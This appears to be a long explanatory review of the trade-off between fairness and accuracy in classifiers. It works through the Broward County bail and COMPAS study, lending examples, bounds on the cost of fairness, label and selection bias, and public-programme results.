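| RobustBench's 28-10 network | 94.78% | 7.6 points | 1.1 points | 86% |
| 28-10 network, published result | 96.00% | 8.9 points | 2.3 points | 74% |
| Best ordinary model | 99.50% | 12.4 points | 5.8 points | 53% |

None of these ordinary models exactly matches the 2024 robust model, which is much larger than the 28-10 and was trained on 300 million generated images. An ordinary network with the same design and data might be more than 96% accurate, in which case robustness currently lowers accuracy by more than 2.3 points. Bunzel recommends training ordinary versions of the largest robust networks to find out.

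Even an exact measurement would not show how much of the remaining loss is intrinsic. Some of it may come from invalid images in training, and better methods may remove more. An accurate and robust classifier may also exist but be impractical to learn from the available data. The loss is much larger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but a larger loss is not necessarily intrinsic. MixedNUTS recovered almost eight points on CIFAR-100 by combining two networks.

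## Bail decisions in Broward County and the cost of fairness constraints

Nobody knows what the most accurate robust image classifier would look like, so we can't tell how much of the remaining accuracy loss is unavoidable. But the most accurate fair classifier has a simple known form, provided we can estimate each person's probability of a positive label. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) used this form to estimate what would be lost by imposing three fairness requirements on bail decisions in Broward County, Florida.

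Judges across the United States use algorithms to help decide whether to detain defendants before trial. One such algorithm, COMPAS, scores each defendant from 1 to 10 on the risk of committing a violent crime. It uses more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history, but not race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of Broward County defendants and found that, among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as risky more than twice as often as white defendants.

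### The estimated rise in violent crime

Corbett-Davies and colleagues took 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and checked whether police had arrested each one for a violent crime within two years. They then trained their own risk model, again without race. If we pick one reoffender and one non-reoffender at random, their model gives the reoffender the higher score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. Adding race did not improve their model.

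Every rule in the comparison detains 30% of defendants, the share with a COMPAS score of 5 or more. If public safety is the only goal, the best rule is to detain the 30% with the highest risk. In Broward County, that would mean detaining 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Even among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the shares would be 32% and 14%.

The researchers then looked for the safest rule that meets each of these requirements:

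- Demographic parity: courts detain the same share of each group.
- Predictive equality: among defendants who would not commit a violent crime, courts detain the same share of each group. This is equal opportunity with release as the positive outcome, since these are the people who merit release.
- Conditional parity: courts detain the same share of each group among defendants with a similar number of prior convictions.

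| Requirement | Low-risk share of detainees | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional parity | 10% | 4% |

"Low-risk" detainees here are those the courts would release if they considered only public safety. Out of 1,000 defendants, the courts would detain 300. Under demographic parity, about 51 of them would be low-risk, and 51 riskier defendants would go free in their place. The 9% rise in violent crime is relative to the number of violent crimes that released defendants would commit under the safest rule, not to the number of defendants.

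### Why the fair rules need different thresholds

Corbett-Davies and colleagues score a rule by the number of violent crimes it prevents, minus a constant c for each person detained. The constant is the harm of detaining one person relative to the harm of one violent crime. Detaining someone whose probability of offending is p therefore adds p − c to the score on average. This is positive whenever p is above c, so the best unconstrained rule uses c as the threshold for people of every race.

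Under demographic parity, the courts must detain the same share of each group, and they prevent the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each. A larger fraction of Black defendants in the data had high risk scores, partly because more of them had prior arrests, so detaining equal shares requires a higher risk threshold for Black defendants. The thresholds might be 20% for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants.

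The proof for predictive equality starts from a rule under which the courts detain some low-risk people in a group while releasing riskier ones. Suppose the courts release 100 detainees who each have a 10% risk of offending. Ninety of them would not have offended, so the courts can instead detain 150 people from the same group with a 40% risk, of whom 90 would not have offended either. The rate of wrongful detention stays the same, but the courts prevent 60 crimes instead of 10. Such a swap is always possible until the courts detain everyone above a certain risk in each group and no one below it, though that threshold can differ between groups.

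A developer can also build the group differences into training. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) shows that penalising errors differently in each group can produce the same optimal fair classifier.

Under separate thresholds, a Black defendant may go free while an equally risky white defendant stays in jail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect US courts to apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding constitutional test, to such a rule. They count this in favour of a single threshold, which holds everyone to the same standard.

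But a single threshold is only as fair as the risk scores it is applied to, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues show with an example. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and the courts detain anyone whose risk is above 30%. An official who wants to free every white defendant could sort Black defendants into risk levels of 10%, 20% and 40%, but give all white defendants the average score of 20%. Each score would match the actual reoffending rate of the people who receive it, yet the courts would detain only Black defendants. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had done this deliberately, but they warn that carelessness could have the same effect.

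### A worked example with two groups

The accuracy lost to a fairness requirement is easiest to calculate with only two levels of risk. Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants. In group A, 60% of applicants have a 0.8 probability of repaying and 40% have a 0.2 probability. In group B, 40% have a 0.8 probability and 60% have a 0.2 probability. Without a fairness requirement, the lender approves everyone with a 0.8 probability and rejects everyone else, which gives it an accuracy of 80% in both groups.

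Demographic parity requires the lender to close the 20-point gap between the approval rates. The lender can reject strong applicants in group A, approve weak ones in group B, or do some of each. The changed decisions are right 20% of the time instead of 80%. They affect 20% of one group, which is 10% of all applicants, so accuracy falls by six points to 74%.

Equal opportunity compares only the applicants who would repay. Of every 100 applicants in group A, 56 would repay, and the lender approves 48 of them, or 85.7%. In group B, 44 would repay and the lender approves 32, or 72.7%. The lender could equalise these rates in two ways:

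- Reject about nine of the 60 strong applicants per hundred in group A. This lowers group A's rate to 72.7% and overall accuracy to 77.3%.
- Approve about 29 of the 60 weak applicants per hundred in group B. This raises group B's rate to 85.7% but lowers overall accuracy to 71.4%, because only one in five of these applicants would repay.

The most accurate way to satisfy equal opportunity is therefore to treat group A worse, which doesn't get anyone in group B a loan. A lender that wants to help group B has to give up more accuracy than equal opportunity requires.

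According to the formulas that Sharma and colleagues use, demographic parity moves each group's cut-off by an amount inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. If group B made up 10% of applicants, its cut-off would move nine times as far as group A's. Changing decisions in a small group adds fewer errors to the total, so the most accurate fair classifier concentrates its errors there.

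### The base-rate bound

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ | base rate of A − base rate of B |

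The proof starts from the definition of demographic parity, under which both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, r. If group A's base rate is 60% and r is 50%, the classifier must be wrong about at least 10% of group A, because each error changes the number of positive predictions by only one. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and r. The distances from r to the two base rates add up to at least the distance between the base rates, so the two groups' error rates do too. If the classifier only approximately satisfies demographic parity, the bound falls by the remaining difference between the groups' positive prediction rates.

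The bound applies to every possible classifier, no matter how much data its developers have. At least one group must also have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. For two equally large groups with base rates of 60% and 40%, the bound gives a ten-point loss, the same as in the earlier example of a perfect classifier.

The bound is much less informative when predictions are uncertain, because it sets a minimum for the total error, not for the extra error that fairness causes. In the worked example, the base rates are 56% and 44%, so the error rates must add up to at least 12%. They add up to 40% without any fairness requirement and 52% with demographic parity.

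Zhao and Gordon illustrated this with the Adult dataset, taken from the 1994 US census. They predicted whether people earned at least $50,000 a year, which 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did, so the bound is 19.7 percentage points. An ordinary network's error rates for men and women already added up to 27.5 points. The researchers then trained the network so that a second network could not easily infer a person's sex from the first network's internal features.

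| Weight on hiding sex | Accuracy | Difference in positive rates | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 18.9 points | 27.5 points |
| 5 | 83.4% | 3.2 points | 29.5 points |
| 50 | 79.9% | 2.8 points | 36.0 points |

The moderate weight removed most of the disparity and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Increasing the weight tenfold lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely changed the disparity. The task itself can hardly explain that second drop, since the network trained with the moderate weight had almost the same disparity without losing those 3.5 points.

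### How the definition of fairness changes the cost

A perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity but, as in the earlier lending example, violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ between groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) uses this to argue against demographic parity, since predictions that match the actual outcomes "can hardly be considered discriminatory".

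The two definitions also respond differently to better information. Suppose the lender in the worked example finds new variables that better separate good applicants from bad ones, while the shares of strong and weak applicants in each group stay the same.

| Probability of repaying, strong and weak applicants | Accuracy, no requirement | Accuracy, demographic parity | Accuracy, equal opportunity |
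|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% | 74% | 77.3% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 95% | 86% | 93.9% |
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 90% | 100% |

As the predictions improve, the accuracy lost to demographic parity rises from six points to ten, while the accuracy lost to equal opportunity falls from 2.7 points to zero. A lender can therefore hope to eliminate the loss from equal opportunity by collecting better information, but it cannot eliminate the loss from demographic parity this way unless the base rates change.

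Equal opportunity can still greatly reduce accuracy when the information is imperfect. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, proved that for some distributions, no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer. In one of their examples, the two groups are equally large. In the first group, three quarters of the members have a 45% probability of a positive label and the rest have a 75% probability. In the second group, half have a 75% probability and half have an 80% probability.

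The most accurate classifier rejects only the people at 45% and is right 68.75% of the time. But it approves everyone who merits approval in the second group and only 36% of those who merit it in the first. The most accurate way to equalise these rates is to approve everybody, which lowers accuracy to 65% and uses none of the information about applicants. The requirement helps the disadvantaged group here, whereas in the lender example it only harmed the other group.

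### What determines the size of the loss

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out how the performance lost to a fairness requirement depends on the data. They define a fairness frontier as the smallest possible loss at each required level of fairness, and stress that this trade-off is "inherent to the problem, rather than one owing to the technique".

The frontier is flat at first because a fairness requirement doesn't reduce accuracy if the most accurate classifier already meets it. If the requirement limits the difference in positive rates between groups, each equal step towards parity after that lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Accuracy starts to fall sooner when the variables that predict the label also predict group membership, as prior arrests do in Broward County.

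A fairness constraint also lowers accuracy less when the decisions it changes were close calls. In the lender example, each changed decision concerned someone whose probability was 0.3 away from the cut-off of one half, so reversing it lowered the chance of being right by 0.6. If the probabilities had been 0.55 and 0.45 instead, each reversal would have lowered that chance by only 0.1, and demographic parity would have lowered accuracy by one percentage point instead of six.

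Menon and Williamson also cover classifiers that cannot use group membership. The best cut-off for each person then depends on how likely they are to belong to the group, given their other characteristics. A developer can train one model to predict the label and another to predict the group, then combine them to reach different points on the trade-off without retraining either.

### The objection that researchers assumed the trade-off

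Cooper and Abrams, in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that most researchers take the trade-off for granted. Researchers often observe a loss of accuracy in experiments and then model fairness and accuracy as competing goals, without showing theoretically that they must compete. This framing hides the possibility that the accurate decision is also the fair one. The phrase "cost of fairness" also implies that fairness is what needs justifying, although one could equally speak of the cost of accuracy.

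The objection does not refute the proofs above, which derive the loss from stated definitions instead of assuming it. Cooper and Abrams accept that such mathematics may be sound but question the choice of what to measure, a criticism that applies more strongly to the Broward County study. Its measure of public safety counts only the immediate effects of detention. If detaining people makes them more likely to face arrest later, a rule that looks safest today might not be safest over several years. The study also uses arrests to measure crime, although police may arrest Black people more often than white people for the same offence.

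Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They also devote a section to the racial disparities that result from pursuing safety alone, and Cooper and Abrams recognise that section as a rare exception to the usual framing. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that policymakers can change the problem, too. Courts could detain fewer people of every race, or require risky defendants to join a supervision programme instead of holding them in jail, so that mistakes would do less harm.

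Researchers also suggest collecting more data, often about the disadvantaged group in particular, to make the risk estimates more accurate. Cooper and Abrams object that this means more surveillance of people whom the authorities already watch more closely than others, a harm that the fairness and accuracy scores don't measure.

### Equal error rates and limited data

Some recent work instead defines fairness as equal error rates, or equal average losses of another kind, across groups. Than (2026) proves in *No-Free-Fairness* that when error is exactly equal across groups, overall error can't be lower than the lowest error attainable in the hardest group. Suppose the lowest error rate doctors can achieve is 20% for one-tenth of patients and 5% for everyone else. Their overall error rate is then 6.5%. Making the two rates equal would raise it to at least 20%, because doctors would have to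 diagnose the other patients less accurately. A similar bound applies when a group is hard only because the model class represents it badly, but a broader model class could remove the added error.

Than also argues that limited data makes disparity unavoidable even when a perfectly fair and accurate classifier exists, but the theorem does not establish this. It measures disparity as one group's error divided by the other's, with a minimum value for the denominator, and shows that in the worst case the average ratio is at least 1/4. Equal error rates give a ratio of 1, which satisfies that bound. The accompanying lower limit on overall error applies to every learning method, including those that ignore fairness, so it does not show how much error fairness constraints add.

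Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, describe the effect of limited data more precisely. They study linear regression with two groups and a single model for everyone, since many lawyers read US lending law as forbidding separate models. They start from a frontier that Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) defined in *Algorithm Design* for a designer who knows the full data distribution. A model is on this frontier if no other model reduces one group's error, or the difference between the two groups' errors, without increasing another of these three quantities.

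A developer with limited data ends up some distance from the point they aimed for on this frontier. Fallah and colleagues prove an upper limit on that distance that holds along the whole frontier at once. The limit shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Even when the overall loss is small, one group's error may rise while the other's falls, so the balance between the groups differs from the one the developer intended.

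The best way to collect data depends on the source of the error. If a lender already knows how applicants' characteristics are distributed in each group, it should collect more repayment records from groups that count for more in its objective and whose characteristics vary more. If it doesn't know this, and the characteristics that predict repayment differ greatly between the groups, it should collect similar numbers of records from each. All of these losses disappear as the samples grow.

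### Estimating the attainable frontier from probabilities

To find the intrinsic cost on a real dataset, a researcher has to estimate the attainable frontier itself. The method that Sharma and colleagues published in 2026 needs only two facts about each person: the probability of a positive label and the person's group. It doesn't use any other characteristics, and it doesn't train a classifier. It works as follows:

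1. Split the people into two sets at random.
2. Choose how strongly to correct for unfairness, and use the first set to calculate the resulting cut-off for each group.
3. Apply these cut-offs to the second set. A person with a probability of 0.7 adds an expected error of 0.3 if the cut-off leads to approval and 0.7 if it leads to rejection.
4. Calculate the difference between the groups from the same probabilities, then repeat with a stronger or weaker correction to trace the frontier.

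The researchers tested the method on artificial data, on images with labels from several people, and on the Adult census data. They compared the estimated frontier with the results of four existing methods. Three of the methods always had higher error than the estimate at the same level of unfairness. The fourth, MIFPO, sometimes appeared to do better, but it calculates a different lower bound, which may be impossible for any classifier to reach.

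Several of the existing methods also had more error than the lowest possible when the fairness requirement was too loose to have any effect. The requirement cannot have caused that excess error, but a comparison with a perfect classifier would wrongly attribute it to fairness.

The theoretical guarantee for the estimated frontier is loose. To be 95% sure that the estimated error is accurate to within five percentage points, the second set must contain about 34,000 people, and for one percentage point about 860,000. The Adult dataset has only about 45,000 records. In practice the estimates varied less between runs than those of the other methods, but they could still be consistently wrong if the probabilities are wrong. For the Adult data, the probabilities came from a logistic regression, a simple model that may miss patterns a better one would find. The estimated frontier is therefore the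 best trade-off according to that model, and the true frontier could be different.

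## Biased labels and the measurement of accuracy

Even a perfect estimate of the attainable frontier describes only the recorded labels, which can be wrong more often for one group than for another. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a widely used US health-care algorithm that used patients' medical costs to measure their medical needs. Less money had historically gone to Black patients with the same needs, so at any given risk score they were sicker on average. A model that ranked patients correctly by need would have looked less accurate when scored against costs.

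### A fair classifier that looks less accurate

Suppose a company has two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in each. Past managers recorded group A correctly but marked 20 of the 50 qualified people in group B as unqualified because those 20 went to a school the managers distrusted.

| Classifier | Selected in A | Selected in B | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth |
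|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects everyone who is qualified | 50 | 50 | 90% | 100% |
| Fits the records | 50 | 30 | 100% | 90% |

The first classifier differs from the records on 20 of the 200 applicants. It also satisfies demographic parity, so the company would conclude that parity lowers accuracy by ten points, when it actually raises it by ten. The base-rate bound gives the same ten-point loss, because the recorded base rates are 50% and 30%. The bound holds for the records, but the true base rates are equal. Robustness tests have a similar flaw when they count errors on attacked images that no longer fit their labels.

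The bias misleads the classifier here because the 20 applicants share a school. If the managers had picked them at random, 60% of the qualified people in group B would still have a positive record. A classifier that couldn't tell those 20 from the rest would do best by selecting all 50, so ordinary training would find the right answer despite the bias. Biased labels mislead a classifier when the errors follow a pattern it can learn, or when wrong labels outnumber correct ones among similar people.

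Demographic parity doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Starting from the classifier that fits the records, the company could equalise the selection rates by adding the 20 wrongly rejected applicants, by adding 20 unqualified people from group B, or by dropping 20 qualified people from group A. All three options score 90% against the records, but the first scores 100% against the truth and the other two score 80%. Equal opportunity would change nothing if the company checked it against the records, because the classifier already selects everyone recorded as qualified.

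### Adding bias to data on purpose

Researchers rarely know the true labels, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, added the bias themselves. They took labels they treated as true, changed some of them depending on group membership, and trained classifiers on the result. Some of their data were entirely artificial. The rest came from the Broward County defendants whom COMPAS had scored, with each defendant's two-year reoffending record as the true label. In one version of these data, they left out some defendants so that both groups had the same reoffending rate.

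They compared an ordinary classifier with three fair ones, all aiming at demographic parity. The first was trained with a penalty for any difference between the groups' selection rates in the training data. The second used reweighing, which gives more weight to training examples whose combination of group and label is rarer than it would be without bias. The third had the same penalty as the first, but calculated on a separate set of people without labels. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which penalises both wrong selections and missed positives.

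When scored on the biased labels, the fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary one, as in most earlier research. The same classifiers were more accurate than the ordinary one when scored on the original labels, and their lead grew as the researchers added more bias.

This result depends on the two groups having equal true rates. In the unadjusted COMPAS data, where the rates differ, the fairness constraint lowered the F1 score on the original labels when little bias was added, and raised it only when the added bias was large. A constraint that removes a real difference between groups can therefore make a classifier less accurate, even when some of the labels are biased.

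The NeurIPS conference accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers were dissatisfied with the experiments. One reviewer objected that all the data were synthetic and that the third method assumes fair unlabelled data. The COMPAS labels are real records, but Wick and colleagues treated them as true only for the sake of the experiment. They acknowledge that the records cover only two years and miss crimes the police did not detect.

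### Missing people instead of wrong labels

Selection bias means that the people in a dataset don't represent the population. Favier and colleagues suspect it in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The data behind its risk model relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been quicker to report foreign nationals than Dutch ones.

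Wick and colleagues tested selection bias by making positive examples from the protected group rarer in the training data, while keeping label bias at 20%. The first two fair classifiers overcorrected and became unfair to the other group, and their F1 scores fell on both the biased and the original labels. The third kept the groups' selection rates almost equal because its unlabelled data came from a sample without selection bias.

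Favier and colleagues explain the difference between label bias and selection bias mathematically. Label bias changes people's recorded labels but not which people are in the data, so a classifier selects the same share of each group in the biased data as in the population. If it achieves parity in the data, it therefore also achieves parity in the population. Selection bias changes which people are in the data, so a classifier can achieve parity there without achieving it in the population.

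For example, suppose two groups each have 200 members, 100 of them qualified, but half of group B's qualified members are missing from the data. The data then contain 50 qualified and 100 unqualified people from group B. A perfect classifier selects a third of the group B members in the data, compared with half of group A. To reach parity with the fewest errors in the data, a classifier must also select 25 of group B's unqualified people. In the full population, that classifier would select all 100 qualified people in group B and a quarter of the unqualified ones, which is 62.5% of group B, compared with 50% of group A.

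Favier and colleagues' analysis also implies that reweighing should correct some forms of selection bias, because it reverses the change such bias makes to the odds of a positive label. But in their own experiment on artificial data, reweighing did worse than expected against selection bias, and they could only guess at the reason. It was also one of the two methods that overcorrected in Wick and colleagues' test, although that test included label bias too.

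The harm may be smaller when people are missing from the data regardless of their labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that flipping positive labels in the disadvantaged group reduced fairness far more than removing members of that group. The flipped labels mainly caused models to recognise fewer of the group's true positives.

### When equal opportunity recovers the best classifier

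Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that training under an equal opportunity constraint can find the best classifier even from heavily biased data. They assume that the best classifier selects the same share of each group and has the same error rate in both. They also assume unlimited data, and bias that affects people in one group at random among those with the same true label.

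Suppose there are 300 applicants in group A and 100 in group B. Half of each group look promising on paper. Of the promising applicants, 80% are qualified, compared with 20% of the others. The best classifier selects the promising half of each group and is right 80% of the time. Now suppose managers mark a random half of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified. Only 20 of the 50 promising applicants in group B are then labeled qualified, so a classifier trained on these labels in the ordinary way rejects the whole group.

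| Training on the biased records | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.75% | 72.5% |
| With equal opportunity | 76.25% | 80% |

Equal opportunity appears to lower accuracy by 2.5 points when measured against the biased records, but it actually raises accuracy by 7.5. The constraint means that a classifier that rejects everyone in group B must also reject everyone in group A. Against the records, this would produce ten fewer errors in group B than the best classifier, but 90 more in group A. The best classifier still satisfies the constraint on the biased records, selecting 80% of the recorded positives in each group, because random flipping removes the same fraction of promising and unpromising positives.

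If label bias is the only bias, the method works when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

Here r is group B's share of the population, η is the best classifier's error rate, and ν is the share of group B's positive labels that the managers flipped. The first term reflects the errors that rejecting everyone would add in group A. The second does the same for group B and is negative when the bias is strong enough to make rejection look right. In the example, the two terms are 0.45 and −0.05. The result also covers data that is missing some of group B, under a second, similar condition. Both conditions hold for any amount of such bias if group B is at most a third of the population and the error rate is below 25%.

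In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved that the method fails whenever either condition is not met. They also extended it to error rates that vary from person to person.

Closely related constraints can rule out the best classifier. Equalized odds also requires that people who don't merit a positive prediction receive it at the same rate in each group. The best classifier in the example violates this requirement because it selects 20% of the recorded negatives in group A and 40% in group B, where many of the recorded negatives are actually qualified.

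Demographic parity would work in this example because the best classifier selects half of each group whatever the labels are, though Blum and Stangl write that parity also has trouble with label bias. Sharma and Deshpande give exact conditions under which parity recovers the best classifier.

A developer could also give extra weight to group B's recorded positives until their share matches group A's. This works when biased labels are the only problem, but it can fail when people are also missing from the data. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, and group B has 800 members. If 400 of its 600 unqualified members are missing, and managers mislabel half of its 200 qualified members, then 400 people remain and 100 of them have a positive record. That share is a quarter, the same as group A's, so the method leaves the weights unchanged even though half of group B's qualified members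 have the wrong label.

The assumption that errors are random matters most in practice. In the earlier example, all the mislabelled applicants came from one school, and requiring equal opportunity did not help them.

### Ideal distributions and what they prove

*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, by Dutta and colleagues, makes a more general claim. If the data separate qualified from unqualified people less well in one group than in another, requiring equal opportunity lowers accuracy on those data. But there is always an "ideal" distribution on which the same fair classifier is as accurate as possible.

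Their example uses exam scores. Unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, while qualified people average 4 in both. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each average, and half of each group is qualified. The most accurate pass mark is 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. With these marks, 97.7% of qualified people pass in the advantaged group but only 93.3% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the second mark to 2 equalises the rates. The table shows how this affects accuracy in the disadvantaged group.

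| Average score of its unqualified members | Pass mark 2.5 | Pass mark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (given data) | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| 0 (ideal data) | 96.3% | 97.7% |

So a trade-off in one dataset doesn't show that fairness and accuracy conflict in every version of the task. But the theorem gives no reason to think the ideal distribution describes real people. The proof starts from the fair classifier and constructs data on which that classifier is best, which is possible whether or not the original data were biased. Dutta and colleagues also note that many ideal distributions can meet their conditions. They suggest choosing one as close as possible to the given data, which is reasonable but isn't evidence that the chosen distribution is the true one.

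Dutta and colleagues' argument differs from the one about biased labels because they assume that the labels are correct. The lower pass mark really does admit 15.9% of unqualified people instead of 6.7%. Rescoring the classifier on ideal data would not undo those mistakes, but a better exam could prevent some of them. They prove that a new variable helps exactly when it carries information about the label that the existing variables lack. Their example adds a second exam on which the disadvantaged group's qualified members average one point more than its unqualified members. Using both exams reduces the accuracy lost to equal opportunity in that group from 2.4 percentage points to 1.6.

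### Students with two sets of labels

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) tested the effect of biased labels on real data. Its SchoolPerformance dataset covers 856 students and has two labels for each. One is a person's guess about whether the student would succeed, based on some facts about the student. The other is the student's actual result.

They trained classifiers on the guesses, using ten fairness methods at several strengths, and averaged the scores over five random splits of the data. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored against the guesses but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods that scored best on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so a school that chose a method by its score on biased labels could pick the wrong one.

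This is better evidence than a simulation, because people produced the biased labels. But *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers who collected the guesses had primed those people to show bias, so everyday records may be less distorted. The dataset is also small, and Defrance and colleagues expect that some bias remains in the actual results. They say datasets with two sets of labels are rare.

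Part of such a gain may come from better generalisation. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) flipped labels in census and credit data and found that fairness constraints could raise test accuracy. The paper suggests that the constraints kept the classifier from overfitting the biased training labels.

### Correcting the labels without knowing the truth

Most developers have only one set of labels, but they can sometimes rule out an explanation for a disparity. Favier and colleagues demonstrate this with invented records of 63 men and 37 women. Every man with a doctorate has a positive label, and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one. If the bias had flipped men's labels at a fixed rate, some of these men would have the opposite label, so the men's labels must be correct, and 71% of the men are truly positive.

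Only 27% of the women have a positive label, but two thirds of the women with doctorates have one. The bias can therefore have removed at most a third of the women's positive labels, so their true rate is at most 41%. This means the true rates cannot be equal if the labels are biased only in this way. In a second invented dataset, the true rates could be equal, but any shared rate between 33% and 67% would fit the records equally well.

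A developer who knows how the bias arose can build that knowledge into training instead of imposing a fairness constraint. In Adriaensen and colleagues' method, the classifier estimates the true label, and written rules convert this estimate into a prediction of the recorded label. Suppose managers marked 40% of qualified applicants from a poor neighbourhood as unqualified. If the classifier gives an applicant from that neighbourhood a 90% chance of being qualified, the rules convert this to a 54% chance of being recorded as qualified. Training compares the recorded label with the 54%, so a label of "unqualified" counts less heavily against the applicant. After training, the developer drops the rules and uses the classifier's estimate of 90%.

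Adriaensen and colleagues trained on biased data, including the student dataset, and report that the method improved both fairness and accuracy on unbiased labels. But the developer has to supply the 40%, either from knowledge of the field or from a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels. Training cannot reliably estimate it from the biased records alone, because different combinations of classifier and bias fit them equally well.

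## Fairness gains without accuracy losses in public programmes

The accuracy lost by making a model fairer can be too small to measure easily. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four settings where a programme could help only some of the people who needed it. They greatly reduced large disparities between groups, and the share of places that went to people who needed help changed by no more than one percentage point.

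### Four programmes with limited places

In each setting, a model ranks people or cases by risk, and the programme helps the top k, where k is the number of places available.

| Setting | Outcome the model predicts | Share with that outcome | Places | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Safety violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
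| School dropout, El Salvador | Student does not return next year | 25% | 10,000 | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
| Classroom fundraising, United States | Project misses its funding goal | 24% | 1,000 | Poorer and richer schools |

Rodolfa and colleagues built the first three models with the governments that run the programmes. The fundraising programme is hypothetical, but its data are public, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

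They scored each model on precision, the share of selected people who turn out to have the predicted outcome. They measured fairness by recall, the share of everyone with that outcome whom the programme selects. Requiring equal recall across groups is a form of equal opportunity.

When the number of places is fixed, precision also determines accuracy, but the same errors change precision much more. El Salvador's model ranks about 300,000 students a year. If its precision falls by one percentage point, 100 more places go to the wrong students and 100 more students at risk miss out. Those 200 extra errors lower accuracy by 0.07 points.

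Before any adjustment, recall in Kansas was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. To remove such gaps, Rodolfa and colleagues gave each group its own threshold:

1. They trained many models on past data.
2. On a later set of people, they chose the most precise model and worked out how many of the k places each group needed for recall to be equal.
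3. They retrained that model on more recent data, ranked a still later set of people, and gave each group its number of places.

The last set did not influence the thresholds, so the test resembles real use, where a programme must apply old thresholds to new people. The researchers repeated the test over five to ten periods in each setting.

In Kansas, the adjustment made recall nearly equal for Black and white people. Without it, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people. The results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each Kansas cohort, varied more. The researchers also tried choosing the best model separately for each group. This was no more precise, and it equalised recall less reliably when a group was small, probably because a model can score well on a small group by chance.

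### Why an undetected loss is not zero

Rodolfa and colleagues tested whether the adjustment changed precision and found no statistically significant difference in any setting, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.84. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were truly none. Data with a high p-value are compatible with no loss, but they may be just as compatible with a real one.

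Suppose precision falls by an average of half a point over ten periods, and the change has a standard deviation of 2.5 points across periods. The p-value is about 0.5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 1.3. To show that a loss is negligible, a researcher has to decide how large a loss would matter and then show that the interval excludes losses that large.

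The small size of the measured differences is therefore better evidence than the p-values. Rodolfa and colleagues call any trade-off "practically non-existent", but a difference of one percentage point would amount to five of the 500 places in Kansas or 100 of the 10,000 in El Salvador. The El Salvador result also rests on only five periods.

### How accuracy changes when a threshold moves

A simple calculation shows how a large gain in fairness can require only a small loss of accuracy. The most accurate fair classifier uses a separate cut-off for each group, so the loss depends on how many people are near the cut-off. Suppose people's probabilities of a positive label are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (a density of 1). Raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.55 then rejects another 5% of people. Their average probability is 0.525, so rejecting them is right 47.5% of the time, whereas approving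 them would be right 52.5% of the time. Accuracy falls by 5 percentage points for this group, or 0.25 points overall.

In general, shifting the cut-off by t changes the selection rate by t but lowers accuracy by only t².

| Shift in the cut-off | Change in selection rate | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 point | 0.01 points |
| 0.05 | 5 points | 0.25 points |
| 0.10 | 10 points | 1 point |
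| 0.20 | 20 points | 4 points |

If a lender raises the cut-off by 0.05 for one group and lowers it by 0.05 for the other, the gap in approval rates narrows by ten points, and accuracy falls by only 0.25 points.

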